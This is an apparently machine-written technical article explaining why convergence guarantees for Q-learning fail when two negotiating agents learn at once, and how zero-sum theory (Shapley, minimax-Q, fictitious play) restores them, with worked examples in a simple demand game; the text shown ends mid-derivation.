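# Why learning algorithms lose convergence guarantees when negotiators adapt to each other

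## Negotiation as a game between two learners

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of its algorithms have a convergence guarantee, which is a proof that the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible, given enough experience of an environment whose rules stay the same. Researchers also train such agents to negotiate over prices, calendars and shares of goods. The other negotiator makes up most of a negotiating agent's environment, so when that negotiator also learns, the rules change and the proof no longer applies. Mathematicians have found substitute proofs for some kinds of game. Whether these cover a negotiation depends mostly on its payoffs, so the first step is to write the negotiation down as a game and specify its payoffs.

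### One learner

The usual model for a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if it does not change with time. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

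The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. For the best policy the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knows these numbers picks the action with the largest one in each state.

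A seller with discount factor γ = 0.9 has an offer of 4. If the seller refuses, the buyer returns with an offer of 6 half the time and otherwise walks away for good. Accepting is worth 4 and refusing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.7, so the seller should accept. If the buyer instead returned 80% of the time, refusing would be worth 4.32 and the seller should refuse. The seller's Q-values therefore depend on the buyer's behavior as well as the seller's own situation, which is harmless as long as the buyer's behavior doesn't change.

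### Two learners

Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game, also called the Markov game, in 1953. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, turns a Markov decision process into a stochastic game by giving each player its own set of actions and its own reward at each step. The next state then depends on the players' joint action. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated one-shot game.

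With these replacements, each player's expected reward depends on every player's policy, so the "best policy" that a lone learner aims for is undefined until the opponent's policy is specified. The severity of this problem depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so both players may gain or both may lose.

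### An alternating-offers negotiation, written out

*Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) puts two-party negotiation into this form. The parties take turns making offers to settle several issues. Each issue has a list of possible values, and an offer consists of one value for every issue. In the experiments, the deadline was 40 rounds, and each problem had between 200 and 1,000 possible deals.

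The state contains the offer on the table, the round number and whose turn it is. The round number lets a stationary policy soften or toughen as the deadline approaches. The player whose turn it is can accept, which ends the game, or make a counter-offer. Many versions also let the player end the talks without agreement. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) lists this option alongside proposing and accepting under the standard protocol. Rewards are zero until the end. If the parties agree, each receives its own valuation of the deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the deadline passes first, both receive 0, which is the disagreement payoff, or what each negotiator gets if no deal is made.

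In the model of Renting and colleagues, each party gives every issue a weight and every value within an issue a score, and it values a deal at the weighted sum of the deal's scores. Both parties' weights and scores belong to the full state because the rewards depend on them, but each party sees only its own. The negotiation is therefore a partially observable stochastic game, in which a player has to act on the history of what it has seen. Renting and colleagues compressed that history into summary numbers, such as the latest offers and how often each side had proposed a given value, and acknowledged that a network that processed the whole sequence might have done better.

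Hidden information is a worse problem for two agents than for one. A lone agent can replace its history with a probability distribution over the hidden facts without losing anything. Garrido-Merchán explains that this fails with two agents because each has to predict the other's next action, which depends on a history that only the other agent has seen.

Haggling over a single price is the simplest case. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the buyer a private maximum b and the seller a private minimum s. A deal at price p is worth b − p to the buyer and p − s to the seller, and both get 0 if they do not agree. Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows whether b exceeds s. If it does not, no price benefits both, and the right outcome is to walk away. A learner that meets repeated refusals therefore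 has to work out whether the other side is bargaining hard or cannot concede more without taking a loss.

### Why bargaining is rarely zero-sum

In the game of Bergemann and colleagues, the buyer and seller compete over the price but share an interest in reaching a deal. Suppose the buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller will accept no less than 60. Any price in between produces a total gain of 40, and a higher price only shifts money from the buyer to the seller. If either side walks out, the total gain is 0. If the total were the same for every outcome, subtracting it from one player's payoffs would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives, and the theory of zero-sum games would apply. The possibility of a walkout rules this out.

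Dividing a fixed pie therefore has a constant total only if delay loses no value and the whole pie is sure to be divided, whether by agreement or by an arbitrator. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic 1982 model of alternating offers, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and each refusal multiplies the value of whatever they later agree on by a factor δ below 1. If the proposer's equilibrium share is x, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx and keeps x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5 the first proposer keeps two thirds, and with δ = 0.9 it keeps 0.526. In that equilibrium the responder accepts the first offer, so no value is lost. Learners who have not yet found the equilibrium will refuse some offers, and at δ = 0.9 each refusal destroys a tenth of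 the remaining value for both of them.

For their interests to be strictly opposed, both sides must also value the pie linearly. Suppose one player values a share x at x, while the other, who dislikes risk, values a share y at √y. A coin toss for the whole pie is worth 0.5 to each of them. A guaranteed split of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second is worth 0.6 to the first and about 0.63 to the second, so both prefer it to the coin toss. Players with strictly opposed interests could never both prefer the same option. Agents that randomise while they learn constantly produce such lotteries over outcomes.

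When there are several issues, the total payoff is no longer fixed, even if agreement is certain and quick. Suppose two parties must settle price and delivery date. The first puts weight 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and the second does the reverse. An agreement in which each wins the issue it cares about more gives each party 0.8, for a total of 1.6, while the opposite agreement gives each 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The Deal or No Deal task, a standard test for negotiating programs, also has this structure, with two players dividing a bundle of items.

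None of this makes a zero-sum negotiation impossible. It does make one a special case, with conditions that somebody would have to check.

### The demand game

The running example is a much smaller game that keeps the main conflict. Two sides have 10 to divide, and each simultaneously demands either 4 (soft) or 6 (hard). If the demands total 10 or less, each side gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get nothing. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

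| | Other side soft | Other side hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Hard** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

The game has a single state, and two learners can play it any number of times. It leaves out counter-offers, deadlines and private valuations.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Hard is the better reply to a soft opponent, yielding 6 rather than 4, and soft is the better reply to a hard opponent, yielding 4 rather than 0. The two equilibria without randomisation are therefore hard against soft and soft against hard. Soft against soft gives both sides the same payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either side could gain 2 by switching to hard.

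In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise. A player will only randomise if its two actions have the same average payoff. Soft always yields 4. Hard yields 6 when the opponent is soft and nothing otherwise, so if the opponent is soft with probability q, hard yields 6q on average, which equals 4 when q = 2/3. When both sides play soft with probability 2/3, each averages 4, and they fail to make a deal one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). Neither does better than the 4 it could guarantee by always playing soft, and together they average 8, compared with 10 in either of the other equilibria.

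In a stochastic game, policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own policy, whatever the starting state. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) restates Arlington Fink's 1964 theorem that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. The theorem leaves open whether players who start with other policies will reach an equilibrium.

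A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker notion that allows the players' actions to be correlated. It is a joint distribution over play that no player would leave for one fixed action chosen in advance. Suppose a coin visible to both sides decides who demands 6 each time. Each side then averages 5. A side that ignored the coin and always played soft would get 4, and one that always played hard would average 3 because it would meet a soft opponent only half the time. Neither fixed action beats 5, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is also fairer than either of the two equilibria it mixes, and no pair of independently randomising policies could reproduce it.

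Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the larger set also includes distributions with more frequent breakdowns. Suppose both sides play hard one time in five, and each of the two unequal deals occurs two times in five. Each side then averages 4. Always playing soft would also give it 4, and always playing hard would give it 2.4, so neither side gains by switching to a fixed action. This distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although its breakdown rate is nearly twice that of the randomised Nash equilibrium.

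### What "converges" can mean

Researchers use the word for several different outcomes, and a good deal of apparent disagreement about learning in games comes from that.

Last-iterate convergence requires the policies in use to settle, while time-average convergence requires only that their average over time settles. The difference shows up in fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 steps, each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium frequency of one half, but both kept switching between heads and tails in ever longer runs. Ozdaglar and colleagues count fictitious play as convergent when the players' beliefs about each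 other reach a Nash equilibrium. Those beliefs are averages of past actions, so they can converge even if the players never stop switching.

The choice of what to average also matters. Two learners in the demand game might alternate forever between hard against soft and soft against hard. The record of their joint play would match the coin arrangement above, which is a coarse correlated equilibrium worth 5 to each. Each learner's own average policy would be to play soft half the time. If both adopted those averages as independent policies, each would get 3.5, and either could do better by always playing soft.

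Payoffs can stabilise even when policies keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, some idealised learning rules circle the equilibrium forever, and the average reward is zero at every point of the circle. Garrido-Merchán warns that the training curve is then flat, which is the usual sign of success for a single learner. Distinguishing this cycling from convergence requires measuring how much a player could gain by switching to its best reply.

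Policies can also settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium. If two agents' learning rates shrink to zero too quickly, both may get stuck playing soft, even though either could gain 2 by switching alone. Pairs that do reach a Nash equilibrium of the demand game may have a combined payoff of 10 or an average of 8, so we can't tell how well a negotiation went just from knowing that it converged to an equilibrium.

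A convergence guarantee normally covers every game in some class, and often every starting point. An algorithm lacks one if someone has found an exception or nobody has found a proof, but it may still converge in a particular case. In the demand game, for example, two players might each switch to the best reply to the other's last demand. If they take turns, they reach an equilibrium after at most one change, wherever they start. If they revise simultaneously and both start soft, both switch to hard, then both back to soft, and so on forever, averaging 2 each. If they revise simultaneously but one starts hard and the other soft, neither ever changes.

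## Why the proof for one learner fails when the opponent also learns

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example of a learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee. It estimates the Q-values of the best policy from experience, without knowing the rewards or the transition probabilities in advance. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent changes one entry in its table:

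new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. All other entries stay the same.

### The proof for a fixed environment

Suppose for a moment that the agent knew the environment and could replace every entry at once with its expected target. This operation, the Bellman operator T, turns a table Q into a table TQ:

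(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, show that T is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two tables by a fixed factor, here γ. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Their largest entries in any state also differ by at most d, averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and γ then multiplies it, so the updated tables differ by at most γd. It follows that T leaves exactly one table unchanged, the table Q* of the best policy's Q-values, and moves every other table closer to it. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 updates.

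A real agent sees one next state at a time, not the average over all possible next states. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) handles this by splitting each sampled update into the Bellman update plus noise. The noise averages to zero because the environment draws next states with the same probabilities P that appear in T.

The learning rates must average out the noise without stopping learning too early. For each state and action, the rates used over all visits must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions, but a constant rate meets only the first, so in a noisy environment the estimates keep fluctuating. Regehr and Ayoub point out that the first condition also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, since finitely many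 rates cannot add up to infinity.

Let L be the size of error that keeps recurring however long the agent learns. Once the noise has died away, the contraction reduces the error to at most γL. So L ≤ γL, and since γ is below 1, L must be 0.

The proof assumes a fixed environment when it treats the noise as averaging to zero around one unchanging T. Regehr and Ayoub prove convergence differently but need the same assumption. They use the agent's record of past transitions to build an artificial decision process whose optimal Q-values exactly equal the agent's current estimates, then show that its rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones. The last step relies on a theorem about averaging noisy samples, dating back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, that requires every sample to have the same mean. If the transition probabilities change between visits, the means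 differ and the average has no fixed value to converge to.

There is little reason to doubt the theorem itself. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) checks its proof line by line in Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics, partly because published convergence proofs for related algorithms had contained errors. This version of the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and reward and transition functions that stay the same throughout. A learning opponent changes both functions.

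### The moving target

Write π_t(b | s) for the probability that the opponent takes action b in state s at time t. The reward and transition probabilities that the player faces are averages over that policy:

r_t(s, a) = Σ π_t(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_t(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where both sums run over the opponent's actions b. If the opponent's policy never changes, neither do these averages. The player then faces a Markov decision process, and the proof applies in full. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, derive the same dependence for the player's best policy, which is a best response to whatever the opponent's policy currently is. Garrido-Merchán accordingly classes the habit of treating other agents as part of the environment as an analogy, exact for frozen opponents and false for learning ones.

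Each opponent update therefore produces a new Bellman operator with its own target table. Each operator is still a contraction, so the learner moves toward the current target, but the target changes before the learner reaches it. Suppose each opponent update shifts the target by at most d, and the learner updates all its entries at a constant rate α. Even without noise, the contraction only guarantees that the long-run error stays within d / (α(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, that is 100 times d. The proof requires shrinking the learning rate to remove noise, but a smaller rate makes this bound larger.

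A small shift in the opponent's behavior can also change which action is best. In the demand game, if the opponent's probability q of playing soft falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the average reward from playing hard drops from 4.2 to 3.6, below the 4 that soft always earns. q also depends on the player's past demands, unlike a market price that drifts on its own.

### Two Q-learners in the demand game

Suppose two Q-learners, A and B, play the demand game repeatedly with a learning rate of 0.5. Each counts only the current round's reward (γ = 0), so an update moves a demand's stored value halfway to the reward it just earned. Both start with Q(soft) = 4, which is correct and never changes, and Q(hard) = 5. Each makes the demand with the higher stored value, but occasionally explores by trying the other.

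| Round | A demands | B demands | Rewards (A, B) | A's Q(hard) afterwards | B's Q(hard) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | hard | 0, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | soft | soft | 4, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | hard (exploring) | soft | 6, 4 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | hard | soft | 6, 4 | 5.125 | 2.5 |
| 5 | hard | hard (exploring) | 0, 0 | 2.56 | 1.25 |
| 6 | soft | soft | 4, 4 | 2.56 | 1.25 |

After the clash in round 1, both learners value hard at 2.5 and switch to soft. That estimate is based on an opponent that demands hard, but by round 2 each learner faces one that plays soft, against which hard would earn 6. Without exploration, neither would discover this and both would keep playing soft, which is not an equilibrium.

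A happens to explore in round 3. One reward of 6 raises A's stored value for hard to 4.25, just above 4, so A keeps demanding hard. If B had explored first, B would have ended up with the larger share. If both had explored in the same round, each would have earned 0 and valued hard at 1.25. A single later success would have raised that value only to 3.625, still below 4, so neither would have changed its demand.

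Hard against soft is an equilibrium, but these two learners don't stay there. B's exploratory demand in round 5 halves the value A assigns to hard, and A switches to soft.

The constant learning rate breaks one of the proof's conditions, but the same learner would still converge against an opponent that always played soft. With no noise to average out, each hard demand would close half the remaining distance to 6. A lower rate would help A keep making hard demands during B's experiment (at 0.1, a value of 6 falls only to 5.4), but A would also keep outdated values for longer. With the rate 1/n, the stored value is the plain average of all past rewards from that demand. After 100 clashes, a learner would need more than 200 successes before hard looked better than soft, and the opponent may well have changed again by then.

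### Rationality and convergence

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria in 2001 for judging a learning algorithm in a game. An algorithm is rational if it settles on a best response to the other players' policies whenever those policies settle. It is convergent if it always settles on a stationary policy. When every player's algorithm has both properties, all the policies settle and each is a best response to the rest, so the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

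Convergence and rationality are each easy to achieve alone. A learner that always demands hard is convergent but not rational, because it keeps earning 0 against an opponent that does the same.

Q-learning has the opposite properties. It is rational if the agent explores enough to learn and eventually stops exploring. The convergence lemma of Belomestny and colleagues holds even if each update contains an extra error, as long as that error shrinks to zero. An opponent whose policy settles causes this kind of error, because r_t and P_t approach fixed limits.

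Q-learning is not convergent, however, and matching pennies shows that the learning rate in the table is not the cause. The game's only equilibrium requires both players to randomise, but a Q-learner that follows its stored values plays one side of the coin with certainty unless the values tie. Whatever pair of sides two such learners settled on, one would lose every round and eventually switch. Bowling and Veloso designed the WoLF algorithm to meet both criteria by varying the learning rate.

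### Ways of coping with a changing opponent

WoLF is one of many attempts to handle a changing opponent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort these attempts into five classes by how they treat the opponent's changes, and illustrate each class with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player scores higher by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Two well-known strategies are Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round.

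| Class | What the learner assumes | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The opponent's policy is fixed | Q-learning, fictitious play | The opponent defects 75% of the time, then changes to Tit for Tat |
| Forget | Recent play is the best guide | WoLF | The convergence guarantee lapses if the opponent uses another algorithm |
| Respond to target opponents | The opponent comes from a known set | A learner prepared for Tit for Tat, Pavlov and a bully | The opponent plays something outside the set |
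| Learn opponent models | The opponent switches between fixed strategies, rarely | RL-CD, which detects a switch and learns a new model | The opponent reasons about the learner |
| Theory of mind | The opponent is modelling the learner | Best responses to best responses, several levels deep | Someone must specify the lowest level, and the computation is expensive |

The survey presents these approaches in order of sophistication, but sophistication is a poor guide to how much change in an opponent a method can handle. It lists seven methods under theory of mind and marks five of them as suited to opponents that do not adapt. These five model an opponent that reasons, but only to a fixed depth.

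### Can a player predict an opponent that learns?

Modelling the opponent's learning restores a fixed environment in one case. Suppose A knows that B is the Q-learner from the table, and A can see B's stored values. B's next demand and next stored values then follow from the current ones by a fixed rule. If A counts B's stored values as part of the state, A faces an ordinary Markov decision process again. The best policy for A, which is bad for B, is to demand hard until B stops demanding hard, which takes one round, and collect 6 from then on.

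This works for one side only. If B models A in the same way, B's internal state contains a model of A, which contains a model of B, and so on without end.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a way around the regress in 1993. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of play. A learning algorithm is such a rule, so an opponent that learns throughout the game is still playing a single strategy that never changes. A player can therefore start with a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies, and revise it by Bayes' rule after each round. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player best-responds to its own beliefs, and each prior gives some positive probability to the strategy the opponent is really using, then both players learn to predict future play and come to play an approximate Nash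 equilibrium of the repeated game. (Their actual condition is slightly weaker.)

The proof relies mainly on the condition on the priors, often known as a "grain of truth". Suppose a seller gives a 1% chance to a buyer who always makes hard demands and 99% to one who tosses a fair coin each round to choose between a hard and a soft demand. After ten hard demands in a row, the odds in favour of the stubborn buyer have grown by a factor of 2^10, from 1:99 to about 10:1. If the seller had started at 0%, its estimate would have stayed at 0% after any number of hard demands, and it would still expect a soft one half the time.

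*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that no prior can give every opposing strategy some probability. For any method of prediction, there is an opposing strategy that makes a soft demand when the method gives that demand a probability of one half or less, and a hard demand otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least one half in every round.

Each player thus has to restrict its beliefs to a set of plausible strategies. Nachbar's main objection is that this restriction tends to exclude the strategies the players will want to use. Suppose each side of the demand game believes that the other plays soft with some fixed, unknown probability. The best response is to estimate that probability from the record and demand hard whenever the estimate exceeds 2/3. But a player who does this is responding to the whole history of play, not playing soft with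 a fixed probability, so its strategy lies outside the set the other side considered. A larger set doesn't obviously help, because responding well to richer beliefs takes a still more complicated strategy.

Nachbar's theorem generalizes this. It concerns "neutral" sets of strategies, which roughly means sets that are chosen without regard to payoffs, treat both players alike, and include the trivial variants of any strategy in them. The theorem applies to repeated games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. The demand game is one of these. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs allow both of them to predict every strategy in a neutral set and also find a best response within it. In matching pennies and several other games, the result holds however patient the players are.

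In the proof for matching pennies, player 2 has a strategy that beats any given strategy without randomisation that player 1 might adopt, and beats it in every round. Player 1 would only choose such a strategy if convinced that player 2 will not play the one that beats it. But under neutrality, player 1 is supposed to be able to predict player 2's winning strategy. According to the abstract of the version published in 1997, each player ends up with a strategy "that his opponent was certain would not be played".

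Nachbar's theorem shows only that cautious beliefs and optimal play cannot rule out a failure to learn, not that failure is certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility result to a larger class of games. *Impossibility of predicting* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some simple games with private information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. This result is more worrying than Nachbar's because negotiators normally have private information, although it covers particular games and not bargaining in general.

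Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong, since players only need to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational learning of an equilibrium is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) instead constructs a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs over the set itself. Even then, players that maximise expected reward under their beliefs may never learn to act well in an unknown environment. Players do converge to approximate Nash equilibria if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and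 acting on it for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a similarly rich set to meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. This does not contradict Nachbar's result, because the set may not contain the best responses that don't randomise.

These constructions show that the condition can be met. They are less useful to somebody building a negotiator, because "limit-computable" means that a program can produce successive guesses that eventually become correct, with no way to tell when they have. Nachbar's diagnosis still seems largely right for players with ordinary computing power: their beliefs and strategies must already fit each other before the first round for the theorem to apply, and that fit is much of what learning was supposed to achieve.

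### Whether convergence is the right goal

All of this assumes that learners should converge to an equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) question that assumption in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An equilibrium identifies a point at which learning can stop, but does not specify what a player should do before then. If there are several equilibria, as in the demand game, the players also need a way to agree on one, and Shoham and colleagues see little sense in assuming an outside coordinator when the players were supposed to learn to coordinate.

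Their example is the game of chicken, in which each player would rather dare while the other yields, but both get nothing if both dare. Against an opponent that learns to play best responses, the best policy is to dare every time, because the opponent will learn to yield. Similarly, in the demand game, a player that always demands hard teaches the Q-learner from the table to demand soft, and then earns 6 a round to the learner's 4. Yet the stubborn player fails Bowling and Veloso's test of rationality, while the learner passes it. Any action in a repeated game both responds to the opponent's past play and influences its future play, and a criterion based only on where the policies end up leaves out the second effect.

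Shoham and colleagues think researchers in the field had never settled which problem they were solving, and they distinguish four. The first is to describe how people learn. The second is to control many agents on behalf of a single designer, who can impose whatever algorithm works. The third is to find learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by switching. The fourth, which they favour for AI, is to find the algorithm that earns the most against a given class of opponents. They cite the Trading Agent Competition, a series of contests between automated traders, where the entrants computed no equilibria and mostly treated prices as outside events to forecast.

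The fourth question looks like the right one for a company with one negotiating agent to deploy, but it requires specifying a class of opponents. The table of coping methods shows what happens when an opponent falls outside that class. Shoham and colleagues acknowledge that the best response may be impossible to compute even when the opponent's strategy is fully known. Convergence also matters more to a designer who controls both sides, such as a marketplace that supplies agents to both buyers and sellers and wants to know how they will behave.

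Shoham and colleagues exempt two-player zero-sum games from most of this criticism. In these games, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a minimum average payoff against any opponent, including one that is still learning, so a player has reason to want it even if the opponent never converges.

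## Proofs of convergence in zero-sum stochastic games

In a zero-sum game, a player can look for the policy that does best against the worst possible opponent. That policy does not depend on what the actual opponent is doing, so a learner has a fixed target again. John von Neumann proved the theorem behind this for one-shot games in 1928, and Shapley extended it to stochastic games in 1953. Later learning algorithms build on Shapley's result but differ in what the players have to observe, whether they have to coordinate, and what converges.

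### The minimax theorem

Take a zero-sum game with one state, in which the column player pays the row player M(a, b) when they choose row a and column b. If the players randomise with probabilities x over the rows and y over the columns, the average payment is xᵀMy, the average of the matrix's entries weighted by how likely each one is to come up. The minimax theorem is the equation

max over x of (min over y of xᵀMy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀMy).

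The left side is the highest average payoff the row player can guarantee itself, even if the column player knows x. The right side is the lowest average payoff the column player can hold it to. The two sides are equal, and this number is the value of the game, val(M).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

In this game, a row player who chooses the top row with probability p averages 3p − 1 against the left column and 1 − 2p against the right. The row player can guarantee only the lower of these averages, which is highest at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. By the same calculation, a column player who chooses left 40% of the time loses 0.2 on average whatever the row player does, so the value of the game is 0.2.

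Players in a zero-sum game with several equilibria do not need to agree on which one to play. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, and let u be the row player's average payoff. Then u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), because x is a best reply to y, and u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), because y′ minimizes the row player's payoff against x′. So u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so all these payoffs are equal. Therefore x′ does as well against y as x does, and y does as well against x′ as y′ does, so (x′, y) is also an equilibrium.

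The argument uses only the players' opposed payoffs, so it also works in a stochastic game if u is the total discounted reward from any starting state. The argument fails in the demand game. If each player follows the equilibrium in which it plays hard and the other plays soft, both demand 6 and get nothing.

### Shapley's contraction

If no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the game's value changes by at most d. Let M and M′ be the matrices before and after the change. For any mixed strategies x and y, xᵀMy is a weighted average of the entries of M, so it differs from xᵀM′y by at most d. If x guarantees the row player val(M) in the first game, it therefore guarantees at least val(M) − d in the second, so val(M′) ≥ val(M) − d. Swapping the matrices gives the other bound, val(M) ≥ val(M′) − d. In a general-sum game, the payoff at a Nash equilibrium can jump after a tiny change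 in the entries, which is a problem for Nash-Q, an extension of Q-learning to those games.

Now let v(s) be a guess at what the row player can expect from each state s of a stochastic game. The guess turns each state into a matrix game, the stage game, with entries

M(a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · v(s′).

Shapley's operator T replaces v(s) with the value of that stage game. If two guesses for v differ by at most d in every state, the entries of the two stage games differ by at most γd, for the same reason as in the proof for one learner. The values of those games also differ by at most γd, so T is a contraction and repeated updates converge to a single v*.

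In each state s, the row player can use an optimal policy for the stage game whose payoff is the current reward plus the discounted v* of the next state. This guarantees an expected stage-game payoff of at least v*(s). Applying the same bound at every later state shows that the row player's expected discounted payoff over the whole game is also at least v*(s). The column player can likewise hold that payoff to at most v*(s), so the two stationary policies form a Nash equilibrium.

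Suppose the game in the table repeats forever with γ = 0.9. Starting from v = 0, the first update gives 0.2. The second adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to every entry, which raises the value to 0.38, and the third gives 0.542. The values converge to 2, the solution of v = 0.2 + 0.9v, and the distance from 2 shrinks by a tenth with each update: 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.458.

The only change from the single-learner operator is that val replaces max. But the new operator doesn't depend on the opponent's current policy, which kept changing the single learner's target. R(s, a, b) and P(s′ | s, a, b) are rules of the game and stay fixed.

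### A shortcut with a flawed proof

Applying Shapley's operator repeatedly is reliable but slow. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) timed it on games with 200 to 1,000 states, where it took a median of 253 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the fastest methods.

Those methods use policy iteration. They solve the stage games for the current guess, calculate the exact payoff of the resulting pair of policies if both players kept them forever, and use that as the next guess. This works with one player because every round improves the policy, but with two players the calculation assumes that each opponent's policy will stay fixed, which is the mistake an independent Q-learner makes. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the method in 1969, and by 1978 Van der Wal had shown that it can cycle forever.

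In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski published a repaired version with a convergence proof. It moves only part of the way to the new guess, choosing a step small enough to reduce the total squared difference between v and Tv. Badger and colleagues found that such a step may not exist, because the total has kinks, and at a kink the search for a step size can go on forever. Their counterexample has three states and a discount factor of 0.6, and only one player has a choice to make, in a single state.

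Their own method checks after each fast step whether the error has shrunk by roughly the factor γ, and uses Shapley's operator if it has not. It also took a median of 2.3 seconds on the large games. All of this concerns computing an equilibrium from known rules, which is easier than learning one. Even so, a wrong proof went more than thirty years without a counterexample.

### Minimax-Q

Michael Littman turned Shapley's operator into a learning algorithm in 1994. A minimax-Q learner keeps one entry for each state and joint action, and after each step it updates

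new Q(s, a, b) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a, b) + α · [ r + γ · val(Q(s′)) ],

where Q(s′) is the matrix of entries for the next state. Once both actions are fixed, the reward and the next state follow the same probabilities whatever either player has learned. The noise again averages to zero around one unchanging contraction, and the proof for a single learner carries over almost word for word. The entries converge to the equilibrium Q-values even if the opponent keeps changing its policy, provided that every joint action keeps occurring in every state.

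The players don't need to coordinate, but according to *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”*, each must observe the opponent's actions, know that the game is zero-sum, and solve a linear program at every step.

Minimax-Q also fails Bowling and Veloso's test of rationality, because it never exploits a weak opponent. Suppose the column player in the table always chooses left. The best reply is top, which earns 2 a round. A minimax-Q learner still chooses top only 40% of the time and averages 0.2.

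### Fictitious play on two timescales

Fictitious play, which plays a best response to the opponent's past actions, exploits weak opponents. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' beliefs converge in every zero-sum matrix game. Ozdaglar and colleagues present a later proof by Christopher Harris that shows where the argument uses the zero-sum condition.

Let x and y be the players' beliefs about each other, a the row player's best reply to y, and b the column player's best reply to x. The gap V = aᵀMy − xᵀMb is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best replies, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the continuous-time version of fictitious play, x moves at rate a − x and y at rate b − y. The gap then changes at rate

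aᵀM(b − y) − (a − x)ᵀMb = −aᵀMy + xᵀMb = −V,

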